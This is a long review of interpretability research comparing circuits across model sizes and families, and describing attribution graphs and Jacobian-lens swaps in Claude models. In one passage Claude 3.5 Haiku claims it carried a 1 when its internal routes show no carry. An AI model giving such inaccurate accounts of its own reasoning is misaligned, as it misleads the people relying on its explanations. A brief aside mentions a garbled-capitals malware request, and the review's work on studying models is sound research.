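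The grouping procedure separated different tasks perfectly. It also put the two variants into different groups in all seven pairs with no transfer. But its groups produced circuits that clearly worked on one variant and not the other in only four of those seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the procedure was not consistently better than random grouping. It seems useful for suggesting where mechanisms differ when the difference is large.

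### Different circuits, one mechanism

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They held the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model sees a series of unrelated words, such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. Four versions of the task each used words from a different frequency band in the training text, and a fifth mixed the bands.

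They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their search removes connections one at a time and keeps only those whose removal noticeably changes the output. They ran every search three times on fresh words, which gave 75 circuits in all. They needed these repeats to distinguish the effect of word frequency from the randomness of the search.

Circuits from different bands did differ, but so did circuits from the same band. To see whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from a core of connections present in all five conditions. They added the connections found in only one band and measured how much accuracy rose, both on that band and on the others:

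transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the original band

If those connections were specialised for rare words, say, they should help little with common ones:

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
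| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

In the largest model, repeating the search on another sample of the same kind of words changed the circuit almost as much as switching to a different kind. Connections that seemed specific to one kind raised accuracy by 0.76 on that kind and by 0.73 on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation. The model can do the task by several routes, and small differences between samples determine which one the search finds.

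They found a more stable core by keeping every connection that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, this core recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core had lost. It also contained the expected mechanism, since induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token were concentrated in the strict core.

To check that the test would not show shared function in every case, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup on MLP layers. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule, and transfer efficiency was about zero. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they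 are this distinct.

Their swap test is less convincing. In the four larger models, replacing a vector from one band with a vector from another produced the expected answer at least 94% of the time. But the swap worked best at a late layer, such as layer 23 of 24, where the vector may already contain the finished answer. If so, the test gives little evidence about how the model found that answer.

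When the main analysis was repeated on subject-verb agreement, with the subject's frequency varying, transfer efficiency was 94–99%. One model, Pythia-410M, kept a small but statistically reliable advantage on the words used to find the circuit.

### What would decide between them

The two studies changed their inputs in different ways. Copying a rare word takes the same procedure as copying a common one, so there was little reason to expect the model to use a different mechanism. But answering a question about the eighth entity may take a different procedure from answering one about the first. Both studies could be right about their own inputs, and the disagreement is over what to infer when two circuits differ.

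The two studies also count success differently. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Rai and colleagues might have recorded this as one-way transfer and a sign of different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. That explanation doesn't directly apply to Rai and colleagues' pairs, which were circuits of equal size.

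The most useful check would be to repeat the search within each prompt variant. Rai and colleagues allowed for chance differences between test prompts, but not for the different circuits that a second search might produce. If two circuits for the same variant failed on each other's prompts, a failure between variants would not be evidence of separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues' repeated circuits transferred almost perfectly, which favours Rai and colleagues' interpretation. But Rai and colleagues found their circuits with attribution patching, which recovered at most 15% of accuracy in four of the Pythia models when limited to circuits of the same size. The check would therefore have to use Rai and colleagues' method and prompts.

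Researchers could also look for connections that recur across most variants of a task and test whether those connections alone handle every variant. Finding a circuit on pooled examples wouldn't show that the variants share a mechanism, because the circuit could contain two, as the mixture of addition and binding did. If one ablation broke the first variant but spared the second, and another ablation did the reverse, that would be evidence of separate mechanisms.

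The best test for abstract structure would swap a causal variable instead of comparing components. If researchers learned where a model stores the position of the repeated name in active sentences, they could use the same directions to try to change the answer in passive sentences. If the model then outputs the predicted name, it uses the same variable in both, even if different heads carry it. The left-boundary variable in Alpaca passed a test of this kind when the prompt changed.

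Another example comes from grammar. In "What did Mary buy?", the word "what" is the object of "buy" but stands at the front of the sentence. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "buy" the gap. Relative clauses such as "the book that Mary bought" have a similar structure. In 2025, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald used interchange interventions on several English constructions of this type and concluded that language models analyse them in similar, abstract ways. The overlap was incomplete, because word frequency, the type of filler and the surrounding context also had effects.

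### Stability and correct answers

If a general procedure lies behind a model's success, an unstable circuit should be a warning that the model will fail on some inputs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested this without deciding which connections belong to a circuit. Each connection e gets an importance score:

c(e) = average of (L without e − L)

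Here L is a measure of the model's performance. Sun ranked all connections by this score for each type of problem and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the connections have the same order of importance for both types.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2 2B, with one to eight digits in each number, which gives 64 types of problem. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the types fell into about five groups. Problems whose first number was longer fell into a different group from problems whose second number was longer. A model that treats a + b and b + a alike should not show this split. Swapping the lengths also changed Gemma's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 types formed one group, so they probably share some important components.

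A change of circuit can be a fault or an appropriate response to the input. Sun tested phi-1.5, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on logical expressions. Parentheses don't affect the value of an expression such as "not (not True)", but they changed the model's circuit and lowered its accuracy by 40%. They also changed its circuit for expressions with both "not" and "and", where a good model should respond to parentheses because they can change the right answer. Accuracy on those expressions stayed fairly stable.

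Sun also found higher stability and accuracy when two larger models reasoned step by step about sports statements. The subsets in that test were random samples of the same questions, so stability there measures how much the ranking depends on the sample. All of these results are correlations between unstable circuits and uneven performance. Because Sun measured circuits and accuracy on the same types of problem, the results don't yet show that someone could use stability to forecast errors on new problems.

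Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, made that kind of forecast. They wanted to predict whether Llama-3 8B would answer an unfamiliar prompt correctly, using causal variables located on familiar ones. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works like this on the names task:

1. Use distributed alignment search on ordinary prompts to locate the variable for the position of the right name, first or second.
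2. Run the model on an unfamiliar prompt and copy that variable's value into several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Check whether each ordinary prompt now produces the name in the matching position. If the model chose the first name on the unfamiliar prompt, the ordinary prompts should produce their first names as well.

If they do, the model probably reached its new answer through the usual variable, and the method predicts that the answer is right. If they don't, the model may have reached it another way.

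Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence and with a classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the last token's residual stream. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Task and change to the prompt | Model's accuracy before and after | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score | Classifier |
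|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Names task, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Factual recall, another language | 90% → 86% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The classifier scored 0.96 on ordinary price questions, higher than counterfactual simulation at 0.91, but fell to 0.63 when only the currency format changed. Many features of the activations correlate with correct answers on familiar prompts, but few still do on unfamiliar ones, and those few tend to be the ones the model uses to compute the answer. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten kinds of change tested across five tasks, and its average score was nearly 14% higher than that of earlier methods.

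This is good evidence that the variables are part of a structure that generalizes beyond the prompts used to find them. But when the names came from another language, the model got about one prompt in six wrong, and on those prompts the position variable no longer worked as it should.

The method depends on having a good simple model of the task. Researchers already had one for names and prices, but the exam questions range from international law to abstract algebra, and the only variables anyone could specify for all of them concern the multiple-choice format. On these questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than the language model's own confidence before the prompts changed, and only slightly better afterwards.

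## Do the same structures recur across model sizes and families?

Huang and colleagues located their variables in Llama-3 8B and predicted errors in the same model. Their result doesn't show that a larger model, or one from another developer, has those variables too. If models share them, researchers can work out a mechanism in a small model and then just check for it in a large one.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

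Early circuit research used models no bigger than GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods on DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, nearly 600 times as many as GPT-2 small.

"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" studied one step in answering multiple-choice questions. A model that knows which option is right must still find that option's letter and output it. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla couldn't do this. It chose the right letter for 26% of a large set of exam questions, where guessing would give 25%, but got 32% right when scored on the text of the options. The 70-billion-parameter version chose the right letter for 68%.

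The final logits depend on the sum of everything the components write, so Lieberum and colleagues could calculate each component's direct contribution without a separate run for each one:

contribution = W_U f / RMS

Here f is the component's output at the last token, W_U is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, and RMS measures the size of the final residual stream. They subtracted the average over A, B, C and D to find the components that affect which letter the model outputs.

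Of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. Copying the outputs of these 45 components from one question's run into another's usually made the model give the first question's answer. Some of these heads attend from the last token to the letter of the correct option and copy it. A head in layer 24 helps them by reading the text of that option.

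The methods therefore worked at this size, but it was harder to explain how the heads recognise the right letter. The researchers compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions encode "the Nth item in a list", and tested this by changing the prompts:

- Changing the punctuation between options, or removing the introduction, made no significant difference.
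- With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance.
- With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla itself did badly.

The vectors for the second option pointed in roughly the same direction whatever its label, but they were shorter for random letters and shorter still for numbers. The heads seem to use both the item's place in the list and something specific to A, B, C and D, so the abstract description is only partly right.

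The smaller Chinchilla models can't do the task, so this study couldn't test whether the structure recurs across sizes. The MIB benchmark later found a variable for the position of the correct option in Llama-3.1 8B. This suggests that two unrelated models may use a similar variable, though nobody has compared the two directly.

### Heads that change jobs during training

The Pythia models are better suited to comparing sizes, because their developers trained every size on the same data and released 154 checkpoints, or saved copies from different points in training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They used the names task and three others:

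- finishing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year
- choosing the pronoun that fits a name
- matching a verb to its subject

At each checkpoint, they used attribution patching with integrated gradients to find the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance.

Models of different sizes learned the tasks after a similar amount of training. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, when the models learned the names task or just before. Larger models learned faster only up to a point. The models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, whose circuits the researchers did not trace, learned the names task about as slowly as the one with 160 million.

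The attention heads that performed a given function kept changing during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the logit of the next item in a sequence (Friday after Thursday), weakened near the end of training while a head in layer 11 took over its role. The model's performance stayed roughly the same throughout.

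Tigges and colleagues checked whether the algorithm changed too, but only for the names task. They divided it into three steps. Induction and duplicate-token heads inform the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers, which then write the answer together with copy-suppression heads. For each step, they used path patching to calculate

share = effect of ablating the heads in question / effect of ablating everything that could feed the same step

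In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares were generally above 50% once a circuit had formed, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. The shares didn't shift sharply when individual heads changed function. The researchers had chosen the heads partly because ablating them made the answer worse, so the heads were bound to have some effect, but they didn't have to account for most of it.

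They also repeated a test that had been run on GPT-2 small. When they removed the position information from the S-inhibition heads' output but kept the name information, the name movers attended less to the right name and more to the wrong one. This is better evidence of a common abstract structure than the shares are, because the same causal variable appears in a family of models that other developers trained on different data.

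The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name, whereas heads of the same type in Pythia help the model choose it, because they mostly suppress the name that appears twice. The smallest Pythia model with a working circuit has no duplicate-token heads, although the larger ones do. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with a correlation between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

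All of this evidence comes from one model family and from tasks that small models can solve. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks allow more algorithms, so models may differ more in how they solve them.

### Three models from different training pipelines

In 2026, Xu made a broader comparison of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMo and OLMoE share a training data source, which differs from Pythia's. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only 8 of 64 alternative sub-networks, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token.

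Xu looked for heads with the attention patterns known from GPT-2 small, then ablated each group and measured accuracy. For the name movers and S-inhibition heads, each group contained the five strongest candidates, and Xu compared them with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. The table shows the change in accuracy on the names task in percentage points, with the average for random sets in brackets:

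| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |

OLMoE's accuracy is low because its top prediction was often not a name, but it ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts.

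A different type of head mattered most in each model. Xu concludes that a head's attention pattern doesn't show whether the model relies on that head for the task. For example, Pythia has heads that attend strongly to the right name, but removing them didn't hurt performance on the task.

A binding task gave an even clearer example. The model reads which city each of two people lives in and must complete a sentence about one of them. In Pythia, removing the five heads that looked most relevant raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of them mainly attend to the first token of the text, as many heads do when no other token is useful. In OLMo, all five corresponding heads do this, yet for three of them, removing that head alone lowered accuracy.

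These results are good evidence that attention patterns alone are not enough to identify a circuit. They are weaker evidence that the three models use different algorithms, partly because ablation can miss heads that have backups. The name movers in GPT-2 small would also look unimportant by Xu's test. In Pythia 1B, removing the S-inhibition heads alone caused a 33-point drop, while removing them together with the name movers caused a 53-point drop and made the model prefer the wrong name. This suggests that the name movers contribute, as Tigges and colleagues found in the Pythia family.

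Accuracy also misses some effects of removing heads. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore affect the choice between names in all three models. In the task about wars, removing the heads that attend to the first year lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, about 5 in OLMoE and less than 1 in OLMo. However, it also shrank the gap between the logits of valid and invalid years by about 2 in OLMo and OLMoE.

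Xu reports that no two of the twelve task-model combinations shared the same most important type of head with a similar effect. This seems too strong given Xu's own figures. In the binding task, previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them lowered performance by 32 and 38 points. Xu also tested only one training run of each model, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

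Xu takes GPT-2 small's 13% accuracy on the names task as evidence that the model can't do it, but a problem with Xu's setup is more likely. In Xu's tests, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of prompts, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3% with very similar sentences. This doesn't affect the comparison of the three larger models.

### Attention type and concentrated circuits

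In an ordinary transformer, each attention head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models save memory by using grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values but have separate queries. Venkatesh argues that this design concentrates circuits in fewer heads, so some large models may be easier to study than people expect.

The evidence comes from comparing Pythia, which uses ordinary attention, with Qwen2.5, which uses the grouped kind. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another until the model lost 80% of its performance. The table shows how many ablations this took:

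| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts known to every model in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The entry for repeated sequences in Pythia-160M means little, because that model can't do the task. The rest of the table shows a large gap between the families and no consistent trend with size. The lack of a trend needn't contradict the finding that larger Pythia models have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues counted the components that are enough to perform a task, while Venkatesh counted how many must be removed before the model fails. These counts can differ a great deal when some heads can take over the function of others.

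But one ablation may not disable the same number of heads in both families. Venkatesh's description suggests that ablating a head sets its values to zero, and in Qwen2.5 several heads share those values. One ablation would then disable six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the other two Qwen2.5 models. Six ablations could disable up to 36 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, more than the 22 needed in Pythia-1.4B.

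Another problem is that the decisive heads for the names task are in layer 0, the first layer, of the two larger Qwen models. Layer 0 is also decisive for facts in these models, which suggests that it does some basic processing of the input that both tasks need. Xu found that removing five random heads from layer 0 of OLMo lowered the score on a sequence-continuation task by 58 points on average. Xu didn't test Qwen, but this result shows why a single critical head in layer 0 needn't be part of a circuit for names. Venkatesh's control removed a random head from a middle layer, so it can't rule out that the decisive heads do general processing. A better control would remove other heads from layer 0, and would also test whether the model can still do unrelated tasks.

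In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the critical head made the model prefer the wrong name, changing the logit difference from 1.37 to −1.03. General damage could produce even this specific error, because a damaged model might simply favour the name that appeared twice.

The smallest Qwen model is a better case for concentration, since its critical head for names is in the last layer. For facts, however, the paper's text reports that this model took eight ablations, while its results table reports one. If the table is right, the number of heads doesn't support Venkatesh's claim that concentration increases suddenly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

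The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training procedure. On the factual prompts, Pythia was given sentences to complete and Qwen was given questions. Venkatesh acknowledges that separating the effects of attention type and training would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. The results show that circuit size doesn't have to grow with model size, but they don't show that attention type is the reason.

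### How to tell whether two models share a mechanism

These comparisons require someone to describe a circuit in each model and judge whether the descriptions match. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. The test is based on the idea that if two models use the same algorithm, then across many possible implementations, a model should be no closer to versions of itself than to versions of the other.

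The test works like this:

1. Take models A and B and find the circuit for the task in each.
2. Make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit. This should leave the algorithm unchanged.
3. Measure how well a linear transformation turns one model's activations into another's, and use the error as the distance between them.
4. Check whether A is closer to its own variant than to B, then do the same for B. Repeat with new variants.

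If n is the number of rounds and s is the number of times a model was closer to its own variant, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Each round has two comparisons. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s = 2n and congruity is 0. If this is true in only half of the comparisons, s = n and congruity is 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms and made 100 transformers that implement each one. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between the four algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between those four and the two that count.

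They then used the names task to compare GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about 2.9 billion parameters. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. They conclude that researchers could interpret Pythia-160M and apply the result to Pythia-2.8B.

The scores fit what researchers already know about the circuits, but there is a simpler possible explanation. Models in one family share training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. A better test would compare models that differ only in their algorithm, such as the GPT-2 models trained to track rearranged objects, some of which learned the associative algorithm and others the parity version. If the method works, congruity between these two groups should be low.

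Sun and Toneva also prove that two models with equivalent interpretations can't have very different representations, allowing for some approximation. The converse is weaker, because when many different implementations fit an algorithm, similar representations are little evidence that two models share it. The method also needs a circuit to start from, so it doesn't avoid the problems of finding one.

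Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests judging models on several criteria separately. Components in two models might correspond in

- function, if they do the same job
- development, if they appear at a similar point in training
- position, if they are in similar layers
- relations, if they interact with other components in the same way
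- configuration, if they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations

Trott considers only the first necessary for calling two circuits the same. The others describe how far the similarity extends.

Trott tried out two of these criteria on heads that attend to the preceding token. The models were nine training runs of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each head's score was the average share of attention that it gave to the preceding token:

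R = (1/(L − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1)

Here L is the number of tokens in a sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the one before it, and the sum starts at the second token. The highest score in each model began to rise after about 2 billion training tokens in every training run. The layer where the strongest heads formed varied more. In the smallest model, it was layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

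Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and had higher maximum scores. Part of this could be statistical, because a larger model has more heads to take the maximum over. Trott measured only attention patterns, and Xu's results show that these can be a poor guide to what a head does for a task.

### What recurs and what doesn't

The best evidence for recurrence is that some functions appear in more than one model. The position signal in the names circuit appears in both GPT-2 small and Pythia, and S-inhibition heads affect the answer in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE. Work on entity binding also supports recurrence, since binding IDs became clearer in larger models and the three ways of retrieving an entity appeared in all nine models tested. But the same type of head can affect the answer differently in different models, as copy suppression heads do in GPT-2 small and Pythia.

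Structures form at similar points in training across Pythia models, though these models all learned from the same data. Xu reports that previous-token and induction heads formed within the first 0.3–2% of training in all three models compared. This extends the finding beyond one family, but 0.3–2% is a wide range.

Attention heads with the same function don't recur in exactly the same location, and a head can change function even within one training run. Their rough depth may be more stable. Xu's strongest candidates for S-inhibition heads were between layers 8 and 13 in all three models. The number of heads is the least consistent feature, because it depends on the model and on whether researchers count the heads sufficient to perform a task or those they must remove to break it.

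Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across models. A claim about a particular neuron in a particular layer is too specific. They also note that even high-level mechanisms can vary widely, as they did in the models that tracked rearranged objects. An algorithm found in a small model is therefore a useful hypothesis about a larger one, but researchers still have to test it in the larger model.

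## What has been found in the largest models, and at what cost?

Large models also do things that small models can't, and for many of these nobody has a candidate algorithm to look for. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built tools for these cases. Its researchers record what is active inside a model on a single prompt and build an explanation from those recordings.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Its main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that led to one output.

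### How to build an attribution graph

Since single neurons are hard to interpret, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace them with more readable units before they trace anything:

1. Train a substitute for the MLP layers. A second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, reads the residual stream and predicts what the MLP layers will write. It does this with a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.
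2. Fit the substitute to one prompt. Copy the attention patterns from the real model's run and hold them fixed, then add an error term wherever the features fail to match the real MLP output.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the output.
4. Remove the features that contribute little. Label the rest by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
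5. Return to the original model, suppress or add a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The transcoder in step 1 works like this:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k ≤ ℓ) W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and a_ℓ holds the strengths of that layer's features. JumpReLU sets every strength below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ is the sum of contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones. Training penalizes prediction errors and the number of active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

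Step 3 is simple because step 2 has frozen everything that would make the effects non-linear. If feature s has strength a_s and the weight from s to a later feature t is w_(s→t), the contribution is

A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

and the total input to t is the sum of the contributions it receives.

After step 2, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the real model, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the substitute works in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a substitute for a small 18-layer model without error terms, and it chose the same next token as the model in about half of the test cases. The features for Claude 3.5 Haiku are less accurate, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% compared with about 11.5% for the small model. The case for any particular graph therefore depends mostly on step 5.

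### Capitals, rhymes and sums

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The graph shows that it both identifies the state as Texas and uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin", while a direct route from Dallas to Austin is also active.

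Lindsey and colleagues then took the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and added the California ones, the model answered Sacramento, as the two-step account predicts. Swapping in places that aren't US states required stronger interventions, so the causal variable may be closer to "US state" than to "region with a capital".

The second case is about planning. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The same intervention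 at other tokens had no effect. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 random poems, and in 70% of cases the new line ended with that word. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

For sums such as 36 + 59, the model uses several routes at once. One estimates the total at about 92. Another combines a first number ending in 6 with a second ending in 9 to get a final digit of 5. Together these give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added final digits of 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

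No step here carries a 1, which is consistent with the benchmark results, where searches for a carried digit in other models mostly failed. However, when asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1. The routes are also relevant to the dispute over heuristics and trigonometry in arithmetic, since each is a heuristic but they work together in an organised way.

One of these features, for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", is also active just before the year in some academic citations. The journal *Polymer* was founded in 1960, and its volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature's use in both written sums and publication dates is better evidence of abstraction than correct sums alone, however many there are.

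The model also seems to separate meaning from language. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, it uses separate features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word's meaning and the output language. Lindsey and colleagues could change each one without changing the others. For example, they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in whichever language the question used. They had to make the replacement features about four times as strong as normal for this to work, which may have put the model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces.

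### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. These cases show that Claude 3.5 Haiku contains some readable structures, but not what share of its behaviour such structures explain.

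The biggest gap is that the graphs don't explain attention. They take the attention patterns as given, so they can show what a head copied but not why it attended to that place. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out the matching of the two uses of "Aunt", which is the main thing an induction head does. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph also doesn't show how the model picked option B. Researchers had made more progress on that kind of question in Chinchilla by studying the heads directly.

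This gap matters because many of the best-studied structures consist of rules about where to attend. An attribution graph would show little of the names circuit, binding IDs or the lookbacks in Llama-3-70B. Failing to find such a structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku with this method would therefore be very weak evidence that the structure is absent.

Ameisen and colleagues describe other failures too:

- On a request for malware written in garbled capitals and misspellings, nearly everything active on the garbled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.
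- A graph shows only active features, but a model sometimes gives an answer because one feature has switched another off.
- Features can be too narrow. On twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", no single feature was active every time, and larger transcoders made features narrower still.

They also changed features in both the substitute and the real model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Many details of a graph may therefore be wrong even if the general route it shows is correct.

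### A shared space for words the model hasn't said

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied newer and more capable models. They ran most experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and used Opus 4.6 for some. They looked for the concepts that a model could put into words at a given moment, whether or not it was about to do so, and didn't try to trace a whole computation.

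Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

Here h_(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts, so it reflects what an activation tends to make the model output across texts, not how the model uses it in one text. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns the final vector into logits gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the set of activations that combine a small number of these directions.

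For example, one prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens finds it in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, they exchanged the spider and ant directions:

h* = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are the two directions, c holds the amount of each in the activation h, and σ swaps the two amounts. Everything else in the activation stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

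On 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before the number of legs. This makes it less likely that the spider direction already contained some of the answer "8", in which case the swaps would prove little.

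Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether they had found the part of the activation that matters. They built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. Then they split this vector into the part inside the J-space, which held only about 10–15% of its variance, and the rest. These are the results for 90 questions:

| What they swapped | Predicted answer came first |
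|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two concepts | 60% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 6% |

A small part of the vector therefore has most of the effect on the answer. The last row suggests that the rest works mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

An abstract variable should also work with more than one rule. If a model represents France in a general form, replacing it with China should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Researchers tested this with countries, months, animals and numbers, using the same swap for several questions. The swaps produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words,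 perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

#### What doesn't go through it

The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that a small amount of information becomes available to many brain processes while most processing happens separately. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division. In one experiment, they gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped its directions for Spanish and French. When asked to name the language, the model said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in Spanish. Results were similar for eight passages.

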